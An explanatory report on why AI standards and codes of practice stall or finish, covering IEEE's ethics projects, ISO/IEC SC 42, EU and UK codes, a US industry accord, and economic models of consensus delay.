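P7006 was meant to specify the technical elements of a personal AI agent, software that would apply a person's rules and values when other machines requested their data. Its application form, IEEE SA's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017), listed an expected 35 or so active participants. The sponsors planned to have a draft ready for ballot in December 2017, nine months after authorisation, and to finish in August 2018. They hoped the work would coincide with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, taking effect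 in May 2018.

None of the fifteen projects finished that fast, and even 7010 needed at least two years. The scope also ranged from data access to "ethics, rules and values", at a time when hardly anyone had a product to standardise. The authorisation expired at the end of 2021, apparently without an extension, and no standard followed. There is no sign of a formal withdrawal, so P7006 is best counted as expired, with the cause unknown. The form shows that the plan was unrealistic, which could explain a delay but not why the members stopped.

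P7008 covers nudging, or influencing people's behaviour subtly, such as through the order in which an app presents its options. It was still open in August 2026, more than nine years after authorisation. The December 2025 extension gave it one year, until 31 December 2026. About two-thirds of the projects extended that day got at least two years. The short extension could mean that the group was nearly done or that the board was losing patience.

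IEEE SA's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* describes P7008 as setting out design, monitoring and evaluation processes, and requiring organisations to produce specific documents as evidence that they took steps to prevent harm. This level of detail suggests that a substantial draft exists. These requirements also make P7008 a process standard, so it didn't stall over the need to agree on a number for acceptable manipulation.

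SC 42 has since taken up the same subject in ISO/IEC 25029, a document on AI-enhanced nudging that reached the enquiry stage in 2026, according to EVS's Estonian catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 25029* (2026). It offers definitions, concepts, guidelines and examples of use, which is less demanding than requiring evidence from every organisation that nudges people. If it is published first, P7008's group will have to decide whether its own stricter standard is still worth finishing.

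An open authorisation is weak evidence that a group is still working. The entries for P7004 and P7008 each list a chair and a status of "Active PAR", but the entry for a group that last met years ago would look the same until its authorisation ended.

### Rating the news

P7011 has the most obvious measurement problem of the fifteen. IEEE SA describes a plan to rate the factual accuracy of news stories, combine the ratings into scorecards for news outlets, and define an algorithm in open-source software to do this. A working method would have to establish what is true in each story in a way that other raters could reproduce.

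By July 2022 the group had settled on a more indirect approach. IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *Meeting #44 Minutes* (2022) note that the group had come up with several attributes as "proxies" for a source's trustworthiness. Proxies are easier to check, but their value depends on how well they track accuracy. For example, if a scorecard gave credit for naming authors and publishing corrections, an outlet could earn a good rating while printing falsehoods. The group would have to show that high scores go with accurate reporting, which leads back to the original problem.

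The group may also have been too small and too far from the industry. One membership list, IEEE SA's *IEEE P7011 Standard for the Process of Identifying and Rating the Trustworthiness*, has seven names. Four members list their affiliation as "Self", and none lists a news publisher or a social media platform. P7011 may therefore have stalled because nobody knows how to measure trustworthiness or because the group had too few of the people who would have to use the result, and the record doesn't show which.

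In July 2021 the group asked its parent committee about covering only part of the original plan, and the committee agreed. According to the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *Meeting #32 Notes* (2021), the committee also explained that IEEE's reviewers would want a credible plan and a draft that was 80% complete before granting an extension. P7011 is still open more than five years later, under an acting chair, so either the 80% test is loose or the remaining 20% was very hard to finish.

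The same committee has since started a related project, P7020, on accuracy and sources in media. The scope in IEEE SA's *Standard for Transparency, Accuracy, and Source Integrity in Media and Public-facing Information* includes tagging quantities and checking definitions against trusted references. These tasks are narrower and easier to test than judging whether an outlet is truthful. But the scope also includes estimating manipulative language and evaluating the reliability of claims, so the new group could have the same difficulty as P7011.

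### Eight years for a matching record

P7012 began in the same committee and on the same day as P7011, 6 December 2017, and IEEE approved it on 4 November 2025. It reverses the usual arrangement, in which a website presents its privacy terms and a visitor clicks "accept". Under IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Machine Readable Privacy Terms* (2026), an individual's software points to one or more standard agreements from a list that an independent, non-business body maintains. The company accepts one, both sides sign electronically, and each keeps a matching record that it can retrieve in a dispute. The standard does not cover negotiation over the terms.

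An engineer can test most of that by checking whether the agreement is on the list and whether the two records match, so difficult measurement cannot explain why the project took almost eight years. Its members reported progress on writing clauses as early as December 2019. The available minutes don't mention a dispute, and the most likely explanation is that a small group of volunteers was working in its spare time. Companies that profit from their own terms had reason to dislike the idea, but they could ignore a voluntary standard more easily than fight it.

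The finished standard covers AI agents acting for either side, so it includes a small part of P7006's idea, without the ethics and values.

### What the faster projects had

The quickest project, 7010, is the only one of the ten finished documents that IEEE issued as a recommended practice, which advises rather than imposes requirements. It helps organisations assess how their AI systems affect human well-being, using a range of existing indicators. It sets no level of well-being that a system must achieve, so the project did not have to settle the question that would have been hardest to agree on.

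That cannot be the whole explanation, because 7001 is testable and took only five years, the median for the group. It contains "measurable, testable levels of transparency", according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains how the drafters made a vague property checkable. They divided the people who need transparency into five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group they defined a series of levels based on what the system must provide. An assessor can check whether a robot keeps a log for investigators without measuring how well anyone understands the robot. This method works when a property can be broken into features. P7011 had no obvious equivalent, because no feature of a newspaper guarantees that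 its stories are true.

The host committee also seems to have made a difference. IEEE's Software and Systems Engineering Standards Committee, which already handled ordinary software standards, sponsored five of the fifteen projects and finished all but P7006. Three of them took about five years. Two of those, IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021) and IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Data Privacy Process* (2022), are process documents that fit the committee's usual work. The third, on employee data, contains metrics and criteria for conformance, but IEEE SA (2021) states that certification is outside its scope. The bias standard, 7003, took nearly eight years, so a suitable committee didn't guarantee a quick finish, though 7003 also had one of the hardest subjects.

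At the SSIT committee's first meeting in February 2018, members were still going through the policies for their working groups and adjusting P7013's scope, according to the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 01 Minutes 22 February 2018* (2021). The committee often struggled to get enough voting members to make decisions. Its *Meeting #15 Notes* (2021) and *Meeting #20 Notes* (2021) record two meetings without a quorum in 2020, and in July 2021 only 6 of 15 voting members came. It finished two of its four projects in the group.

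P7012 and P7014 both had grants from within IEEE, and the available minutes mention none for P7011 or P7013. The grants may have helped, or IEEE may have given them to groups that were already working well. At P7014, the empathy project, some members were reluctant to accept payment for their work on a related toolkit. The group got more visible help from a technical editor, who turned members' contributions into sections of a standard. Even so, P7014 was still working on the draft's structure in July 2022, though it had planned to submit the draft in autumn 2021, and it did not get approval until 2024.

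This comparison covers nine projects in two committees that worked on different subjects, but it suggests a cause that has little to do with AI. Someone has to write the clauses, answer the comments and get enough people into a meeting, which is harder for a new committee of volunteers than for an old one.

### The failures at SC 42 are harder to see

Portail Qualité counted 44 published SC 42 standards in July 2026 and 48 in development. We can't calculate a completion rate from these figures, as we can for IEEE's ethics series, because they leave out any projects that SC 42 cancelled or restarted under another number. They also don't show whether any document began as a full standard and ended as something weaker. No SC 42 failure is as well documented as P7013, but this is weak evidence that SC 42 fails less often, because IEEE's social implications committee put its minutes on a public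 website, while ISO and IEC committees generally share their working papers only with members.

The document types are more informative. In Luxembourg's selection of major SC 42 work, the published full standards include ones on terminology, the data life cycle, a taxonomy of transparency, and management systems. The documents on treating unwanted bias and explaining a model's decisions are Technical Specifications, a lesser type. SC 42 may have chosen that type from the start, so neither counts as a conversion. ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring the performance of classifiers, is moving in the opposite direction. SC 42 published it as a Technical Specification in 2022 and is now developing it as a full standard with a wider range of tasks.

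Methods for evaluating the accuracy of language software are also still in development, as is a series on testing AI. But the pattern has exceptions, because SC 42 has already published work on assessing the robustness of neural networks and on data quality. At least five of the thirteen major projects that Luxembourg lists as in development have "guidance" in their titles, including those on human oversight and on societal and ethical concerns. Companies have less to disagree about when a document offers guidance, but auditors also have less to check.

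SC 42's best-known success is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. Like EN 18286, it builds on ISO's common text for management systems, so its drafters did not have to invent the basic framework. An organisation that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, run internal audits and correct the problems it finds. It must also choose from a list of controls and justify any that it leaves out.

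ISO/IEC 42006 followed in 2025 and set requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those management systems. For about two years before that, companies could seek certification to 42001 even though the certifiers had no international AI-specific standard to follow. The two standards provide requirements for checking an organisation and its certifiers, but neither sets a performance threshold for the AI system.

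## Do codes of practice and other faster routes get finished?

A government that does not want to wait for a standards committee can produce a code of practice instead. Britain and the EU started three AI codes in 2023 and 2024, and finished two.

| | UK: copyright and AI | EU: general-purpose AI | UK: cyber security of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | Intellectual Property Office | European Commission | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
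| Who settled the text | AI companies and rights holders, by agreement | 13 independent experts | The department |
| What was at stake | Access to copyrighted works, and payment for them | How to meet duties already in the AI Act | Basic security practice |
| If talks failed | The existing law stayed in place | The duties applied anyway, and the Commission could write its own rules | The department could still publish |
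| Result | Promised for summer 2023, abandoned in February 2024 | Due by 2 May 2025, published on 10 July 2025 | Draft in May 2024, final text on 31 January 2025 |

### Four months of copyright talks

The British dispute over AI and copyright began before the code of practice. Developers train AI models on large collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. In 2022 the government planned to let anyone mine copyrighted works for data, even commercially, with no way for the owners to opt out. It dropped the plan after a backlash from the music and publishing industries, according to Wolters Kluwer's *UK’s short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI and copyright*.

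In March 2023 the government instead promised a code of practice by the summer. An AI firm that committed to the code could expect rights holders to offer it a reasonable licence. The Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the agency responsible for copyright policy, chaired a working group that began meeting in June.

The group seems to have had the right companies. Its members included OpenAI, Stability AI, Microsoft and IBM, along with Getty Images, the BBC, UK Music and the Copyright Licensing Agency. Officials from the culture department and the competition regulator observed. The group's task was to identify the barriers to AI firms using protected works, address creators' concerns, and set out what each side could expect of the other.

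The code was not finished by the summer date or by a new one in the autumn. The government still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the full group had met for the last time on 12 October, according to Out-Law's *UK AI copyright code initiative abandoned*. On 6 February 2024 the government announced that the group "will not be able to agree an effective voluntary code".

The simplest explanation is that the two sides wanted opposite things. Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Out-Law that AI developers want unrestricted access to as much data as possible, while owners of creative work need to protect their royalties. Negotiators can often find wording that hides a difference of principle, but that is harder with a licence fee, which one side pays and the other receives.

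Both sides also had little reason to give way. If the talks failed, the courts would go on interpreting the existing law, and Getty was already suing Stability AI. The IPO said the government might legislate if the industry did not act, but it did not say what the law would contain, so each side could hope to be favoured. A House of Lords committee wanted a firmer deadline, with ministers preparing to legislate if the talks had not succeeded by spring, but its report came out four days before the government gave up.

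The Wolters Kluwer post puts more weight on secrecy. The IPO chose the members without an open call and published only their names and the terms of reference. The post contrasts this with the US Copyright Office, which livestreamed its listening sessions on AI and received more than 10,000 replies to a consultation. The criticism of the process is fair, but secrecy explains the failure less well. The Copyright Office was collecting opinions, which is much easier than getting opponents to agree, and an audience might have made the British negotiators less willing to compromise.

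The terms of reference also stated that members were not being asked to endorse the result, personally or for their employers. So the group failed to agree even though the text would not have committed its members to anything. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary at the time, said there was some common ground on transparency. A narrower code on disclosing training data might have succeeded, but the government took that subject into new talks led by ministers.

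### The EU code had a law behind it

The EU did finish a copyright chapter in its code for general-purpose AI models, but its drafters had an easier task than the British group. A 2019 directive already allowed developers to mine works they could lawfully access, unless the owner had reserved the right, and the AI Act required a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The drafters only had to describe what that policy should contain, whereas the British group had to negotiate the terms on which developers could use copyrighted works.

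The Commission also arranged the drafting differently. According to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*, it put 13 independent experts in charge, and they took input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Companies and campaigners commented on successive drafts but could not vote them down. A company that disliked the final text could refuse to sign it, but the text was still available to everyone else.

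The code took a little over nine months from the first plenary meeting on 30 September 2024. The AI Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, which the experts missed by ten weeks. The delay was short by the standards of JTC 21, but it used up most of the time companies had to prepare. Andrews noted in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the text came out three weeks before the legal duties began.

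Those duties would have started on 2 August 2025 with or without a code. If the experts had failed, the Act allowed the Commission to set common rules itself, so a company could not expect to avoid regulation by delaying the drafting. Two cases are too few to show whether this fallback mattered more than the settled law or the absence of a vote, but the British talks had none of the three.

On 1 August the Commission confirmed the code as an official way to demonstrate compliance. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. It gives no reason for the lower number, but the large companies Kroet named were all still listed, as were OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI.

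Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The well-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not among the signatories. Letting companies sign chapters separately probably helped, because a company that objected to the copyright terms could still accept the safety ones.

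Signing has practical benefits. The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, while a company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way of demonstrating compliance that the code offers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration criticised the Commission's move. There has been little enforcement to test these expectations, because the Act gave the Commission no power to fine these providers until August 2026.

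The signatories have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to apply the code consistently. The Commission has now convened the drafting, helped judge whether the code was adequate, and taken the lead in discussing what it means, and it also enforces the law behind it. The code was produced faster because standards bodies did not draft it and vote on it, but this also made it less independent of the Commission.

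### From a British code to a European standard

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology could publish its cyber security code for AI without a deal between opposing sides. It drew on guidelines that the country's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies abroad had published in November 2023. It released a draft for comment in May 2024 and published the final *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025.

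The department had planned from the start to take the code to ETSI. ETSI published a version of it as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. By mid-January 2026 it was a full European standard, EN 304 223, which national standards bodies had approved. The process took about 20 months from the first public draft.

Britain had used the same route for internet-connected household products. A government code of October 2018 became an ETSI specification in February 2019 and a European standard in June 2020, also 20 months after the code. British law has required manufacturers to meet some of its provisions since April 2024, including a ban on universal default passwords.

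JTC 21's cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282, covers many of the same topics as ETSI's EN 304 223 but was still in development in July 2026. ETSI had the advantage of starting with a complete text that one author had already revised after consultation. It also did not have to match every clause to an article of the AI Act or satisfy the Commission's reviewers. As a result, though, EN 304 223 gives companies no presumption of conformity with the Act.

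The content of the British code was also relatively easy to agree on. Its 13 principles cover matters such as staff training, tracking an organisation's AI assets, and disposing of old models and data safely. It requires security testing before release but sets no general pass mark. Most companies already accept the case for good security, and better security at one firm does not take income from another.

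This route sacrificed less scrutiny than the other two codes did. One department controlled the early drafting, when a committee might have spent months on basic definitions, but national bodies still voted on the text before it became a European standard. The same method would be riskier for a contested subject, because the government that writes the first draft also chooses which questions later committees argue about.

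### Letting the Commission write the rules

If a standards body fails to deliver, the European Commission can adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications, through an implementing act. The AI Act gives the Commission this power for high-risk systems. Systems that met the specifications would receive a presumption of conformity, a legal benefit that a code of practice does not provide.

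The Commission has been reluctant to use common specifications. In late 2025, after proposing to postpone the high-risk rules, it planned to issue non-binding guidelines explaining what companies should do if standards were still unavailable, according to documents described in CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Guidelines are quicker to write and easier to correct than common specifications, but following them would not give a company a presumption of conformity.

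Common specifications can be slow too. The EU's regulation on diagnostic tests dates from 2017 and began to apply in May 2022. The Commission adopted common specifications for the highest-risk tests, including those for HIV and hepatitis, in July 2022, more than five years after the law was passed. They contain specific performance requirements, such as how many known positive samples a manufacturer must test and what share the test must detect. But the Commission was building on earlier EU specifications for the same kinds of test. It would have no such text to start from if it wrote common specifications for bias or human oversight in AI.

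The strongest objections to common specifications concern how the Commission would write them. Before the Commission requests a harmonised standard, it has to consult interested parties and get member states' approval. A September 2025 policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, found it less clear who would prepare common specifications and how open the process would be. Ten sectoral laws already provided for them, and the Commission had proposed adding them to sixteen more, without explicitly requiring that harmonised standards be considered first.

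*Common specifications*, a position paper from the employers' federation BusinessEurope, accepts such specifications only as a time-limited fallback under strict criteria. The federation's members have a stake in the present system because they help write the standards, but their concern is reasonable. If the Commission can replace a standard whenever the work becomes difficult, companies have less reason to send engineers to the committee.

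International reach is also at risk, partly because of a different kind of copyright dispute. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case on public access to harmonised standards. ISO and IEC, which earn money by selling their documents, sued the Commission. Kommerskollegium reported that no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts had been provided for citation since the ruling. Common specifications would not avoid the problem, because the Commission's rules could diverge from those used elsewhere if it left out the international standards, and copying them into a free EU document without paying would invite another lawsuit.

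### The October 2026 reform

The Commission has since proposed changing the whole system, as it announced on 6 October 2026 in *La Comisión adopta una propuesta para acelerar el desarrollo de normas* (2026). Its June 2025 evaluation of the EU's standardisation law had drawn attention to the slow pace of the work, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026).

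According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal would set clearer deadlines for requested standards and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications. Companies could use interim documents to support their claims of conformity while a full standard was being developed. The Commission could also use more technical specifications from outside the official European bodies, and bring in other standards organisations for urgent or highly specialised needs. The Commission estimates that together these measures would meet its four-year target for the average standard.

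Four years from the Commission's first request for AI standards would be May 2027, about half a year before the postponed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin. But Parliament and the Council still have to examine the reform, so it may come too late for the standards JTC 21 is already writing.

Interim documents look like the most useful change for AI. Davide Galli, president of the small-business association SMEunited, said that citing Technical Specifications could give smaller companies a presumption of conformity sooner. A committee that had agreed on most of a text could release that part without waiting for the rest. This would help less if the disagreement was about the test itself, because the interim document would have to leave the test out.

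Bringing in other organisations is less certain to save time. A specialised body might already have the engineers and a draft, as ETSI did with the British code. However, IEEE's ethics projects, which ran outside the European system, still took a median of about five years.

CEN and CENELEC support the aim of faster standards but warn that several parts of the proposal could weaken and fragment the system, according to a statement in Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026). They have an obvious interest in keeping competitors out. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three small-business associations also warn of fragmentation, though small businesses have less to gain from protecting the two bodies. The associations also fear that the cost of making standards free to read will come out of the money that pays for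 their experts to attend committees. Small companies would then have less influence on what the standards require.

Software groups see the reform more favourably. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source. He argued that the old law had adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies. Open-source developers often work outside national standards bodies, so they have more to gain from new ways to take part in standardisation.

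The proposal would also oblige standards bodies to improve participation by small firms, civil society and academics, and introduce new transparency requirements. These aims can slow the work, because more participants usually submit more comments. The consumer organisation ANEC, in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, insists that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. It also wants a permanent assessment team inside the Commission to replace the outside consultants who check draft standards. Such a team might give drafters more consistent advice. The European Ombudsman also asked in November for more openness in AI standards.

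### Four months to write minimum standards

The White House has set a much tighter schedule. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on the safety of advanced AI. The commitments include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

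Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, four months after the signing. By comparison, the enquiry vote on a draft, just one stage of ISO's process, takes almost three months.

The accord has a good chance of meeting that date. It involves only six companies, and standards for internal controls can focus on responsibilities and procedures, as EN 18286 does, without setting a maximum level of risk for a model. A short deadline will make that approach more attractive, because the companies could spend all four months arguing about a single risk threshold.

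Meta's participation suggests that it finds this arrangement easier to accept than the EU code. The legal consequences may matter as much as the content. In Europe, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the law behind the code. In the US, Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president stressed that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to "police yourselves".

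Outside auditors partly answer that criticism. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, a month before the minimum standards are due. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors check the books against published rules that somebody else wrote. An AI auditor appointed in December will have to start with the company's own description of its controls, or wait for the standards before judging whether the controls are adequate.

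The accord also lacks the international reach of an ISO or European standard. Its signatories sell their products around the world, but no foreign standards body has adopted it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. If that happens, minimum standards drafted in four months for six volunteers could apply to companies that had no part in writing them.

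## How do conflicting interests and consensus rules cause delay?

A standards committee that works by consensus has to satisfy, or at least wear down, every important interest group, so any of them can delay a standard by holding out for a better text. Economists model this as a war of attrition. Two sides would both rather have a standard than none, but each prefers its own version, and both lose by waiting. The delay lasts until one side gives up and accepts the other's text.

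### Two stubborn companies

Suppose two companies want different versions of a standard. Each gains W if its own version is adopted and a smaller amount, L, if its rival's is. The stake is W − L. Each month without agreement costs each company c in salaries, travel and the lost benefits of having a standard.

A company that holds out for another month pays c for a chance to win the stake, W − L. This is worthwhile only if the rival is likely enough to yield that month. The company is indifferent between holding out and yielding when the rival yields at a rate of c/(W − L) per month. In the symmetric case, both companies yield at that rate. Either one can end the contest, so it ends at twice that rate, and the average delay is (W − L)/(2c) months.

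With a cost of 1 a month, the average delay is 6 months for a stake of 12 and 24 months for a stake of 48. These numbers are illustrative. The delay in any one contest can be far from the average, so the table includes the chance that the two sides are still deadlocked after 36 months, ISO's new limit for a project to reach its approval stage.

| Stake | Monthly cost to each side | Average delay | Chance of deadlock after 36 months | Average total cost to each side |
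|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 6 months | 0.2% | 6 |
| 48 | 0.5 | 48 months | 47% | 24 |
| 48 | 1 | 24 months | 22% | 24 |
| 48 | 2 | 12 months | 5% | 24 |

A higher monthly cost shortens the contest in proportion, so each side always spends half the stake on average. Each side also has an even chance of winning the stake, so on average it gains nothing by fighting. A coin toss on the first day would give both companies the same odds for free. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) credits this result to a 1988 model by Farrell and Saloner, in which committees were more likely than markets to settle on a common standard but were slow to do so.

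The result depends on the sides being evenly matched. If everyone expects one company never to yield, its rival should give up at once. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM may once have had that position in computing. Each side must also prefer the other's standard to no standard. In the British copyright talks, each side could fall back on the existing law, so neither had to yield.

### Waiting can pick the better proposal

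A coin toss picks the worse of two proposals half the time, whereas in Farrell and Simcoe's model, holding out leads to the better one becoming the standard. Each sponsor knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. Both benefit from a better standard, though the winner gets the larger share, and both lose by waiting because the benefits arrive later. A sponsor with a good proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer, and the sponsor of the weaker proposal yields first.

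The drawback of this process is delay. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as (W − L)/L, where W is the winner's share and L is the loser's. If the winner's share is 3 and the loser's is 2, vested interest is 0.5. If the winner's share rises to 4, vested interest doubles to 1, and every sponsor waits twice as long before yielding. With almost no vested interest, the better proposal still wins, with almost no delay. The process works worst when both proposals are good, because both sponsors hold out for a long time and the winning proposal is only slightly better than the losing one.

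The proposed remedy is to let the contest run for a while, so that weak proposals drop out, and then have a neutral party choose. Even a party that knows nothing about the proposals' quality can improve matters by choosing at random. One real-world equivalent is a government agency that must decide by a deadline but will accept an agreement reached before then. Similarly, the European Commission could write its own rules if the drafting of the EU's code for general-purpose AI models failed.

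The small drafting group that CEN and CENELEC requested in autumn 2025 was a different kind of tie-breaker. Its members were to be experts already active in JTC 21, so they would know the subject but might favour one side. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a tie-breaker must be neutral, which is a good reason to take the project leaders' complaint about handpicked experts seriously.

Cancelling late projects is a weaker remedy, because the same people can start again. More frequent meetings may not help, since the contest ends when somebody yields, however long the members have talked. Farrell and Simcoe cite IEC's 1994 annual report, which recorded a 60% cut in the time for approval and publication but almost no change in the time for earlier stages, where members prepare and negotiate the text. JTC 21's strict time limits for answering comments could have the same weakness if the comments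 reflect a real conflict.

The model also leaves out compromise, which real committees use routinely. When negotiators for the V.42 modem standard reached an impasse in the 1980s, they included both competing protocols. An AI committee can do something similar by letting each provider choose its own measure of accuracy. The committee then finishes sooner, but its standard lacks a shared accuracy test, so a quick agreement can hide a conflict. Compromise can also fail. An IEEE committee on ultra-wideband wireless networking disbanded after three years because its two camps, each with its own consortium, could not agree.

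Voting rules also limit how long one side can hold out. At ISO, a lone objector can slow a draft but needs allies to defeat it, whereas in the simplest models everyone must agree.

### What happened when the internet became a business

In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) used the records of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, to test whether conflict slows real committees. The IETF's early members were mostly academic and government researchers, but private companies supplied about half of its participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001.

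Simcoe measured the time from first version to last for 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003. He used the "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of organisations on a group's mailing list that had commercial internet addresses, as a proxy for conflict. Companies with products to protect usually have more to lose from the wrong standard than researchers do.

Commercial subjects might also be more complex, which would make a simple comparison misleading. Simcoe therefore used a control group of documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse as standards. They go through the same process, often in the same groups, but there is little reason to fight over them because nobody has to follow them. Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time for a standard, relative to these documents. Commercial participation rose by about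 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight extra months. The average standard took 774 days, or a little over two years.

The estimate fell to 5.4 days when he compared documents within the same working group, and rose to 12.3 days when he accounted for authors moving controversial drafts off the standards track. The effect was strongest for standards close to the applications people use, such as instant messaging, where Microsoft and AOL had submitted rival proposals. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer, again relative to the control group, perhaps because those authors had less to offer in a bargain.

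This is good evidence that conflict causes delay, but it also suggests that most of the IETF's slowdown had other causes. The time to finish a standard grew by 49 days a year, while the time to finish an unendorsed document grew by 31. If nobody fights over the unendorsed documents, something else, such as heavier workloads or harder technology, caused nearly two-thirds of the slowdown.

Simcoe's measure is indirect too, because an email address shows a person's employer but not what they argued for. A second proxy, based on patents held by the authors' employers, had no clear effect in the main comparison. That comparison also excludes expired drafts, so it misses any conflict bad enough to kill a proposal, although a separate analysis that included those drafts gave a similar result. Finally, a company that loses a fight over an internet protocol still gets products that work together,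 while one that loses over an AI safety standard may get only higher costs and so has less reason to yield.

### Who gains when a legal standard is late?

Companies have more at stake in what a standard says when it has legal force. A company whose existing practice matches a harmonised standard gets the presumption of conformity with little extra work, while a competitor may have to rebuild its testing or prove compliance some other way. The stakes are limited, because companies can still develop high-risk systems without the standards. Kroet reported a Commission spokesperson's reminder that the standards "are not mandatory", though they make compliance much easier.

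Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for governing AI mainly through voluntary private standards, partly because several standards can then compete. Companies would have less at stake in each committee, since one that lost could follow another standard or none. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that voluntary standards would also be easier to ignore and that industry could capture the process.

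The law also increases what companies lose by waiting. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that a medium to large company spends about $50,000 a year to take part in one standards body. If two such companies each had $1 million at stake and attendance were their only cost, the formula would give an average delay of ten years. Companies normally have a stronger reason to settle, because they also lose something every month they lack a standard. A law with a fixed starting date increases that loss, because if the standard isn't ready by then, they will have to comply without its help.

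A law that doesn't take effect until the standard is finished can reward companies for delaying it. If compliance would cost a company $20,000 a month, the company saves that amount for every month the committee fails to finish. That is far more than it spends on meetings, so it has no reason to yield. Its opponents may see this and give in early, which produces a weak standard on time. But if the company wants the delay itself, it can meet each concession with a new objection.

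The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have created an incentive to delay standards. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and the duties for AI in regulated products twelve months after. The proposal also set final dates, which would have limited the gain from delay. Legislators later dropped the link to readiness and kept only the dates.

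Industry groups had asked for similar terms. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* called for enforcement to wait until August 2027 or six months after all the relevant standards and guidance were in place, whichever came later. *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, asked for 24 more months. According to CADE, some governments also wanted to freeze parts of the Act until the standards were ready.

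These requests are evidence that many companies wanted their duties to start later, but not that anybody slowed down a committee to cause a delay. A small firm that cannot afford to prove compliance another way has a legitimate reason to want the standards finished before its duties start. Bitkom also wanted the standards to draw on existing industry practice wherever possible, which would probably have sped up drafting.

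The timing is stronger evidence against deliberate obstruction as the main cause. JTC 21 had missed both of its deadlines before the Commission proposed linking the start of the duties to the standards. Until then, the duties were due to start in August 2026 whether or not the standards were ready, so delay hurt the companies that had to comply. Some may have guessed that late standards would force a postponement. When Smith reported that the standards had slipped to 2026, he mentioned claims that the Commission was considering one.

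Anyone who made that guess was right. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, welcomed the political agreement on postponement as recognition that the Act "cannot work effectively without clear standards". The new fixed dates will put less pressure on companies to compromise if they expect legislators to reason the same way in 2027.

Outsiders cannot check who delayed which draft. The European Ombudsman noted in her inquiry that JTC 21 shares its minutes and participant lists among its participants. The Commission told a complainant that it could not share the minutes with the public because of data protection and copyright.

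### International texts or European ones?

One conflict is easier to follow because the committees took formal positions on it. JTC 21 can adopt an ISO/IEC standard, develop a text in parallel with SC 42, or write its own. The Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out in 2024 that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time and that Europe could adopt international work instead.

Companies that sell in many countries have reason to prefer a single standard. Fairness is another concern, according to an article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. European national bodies vote on both international and European standards, which critics call "two bites at the cherry", while other countries cannot vote on European standards that affect their exporters. The article also warns that standards written only to serve one region's law can become trade barriers.

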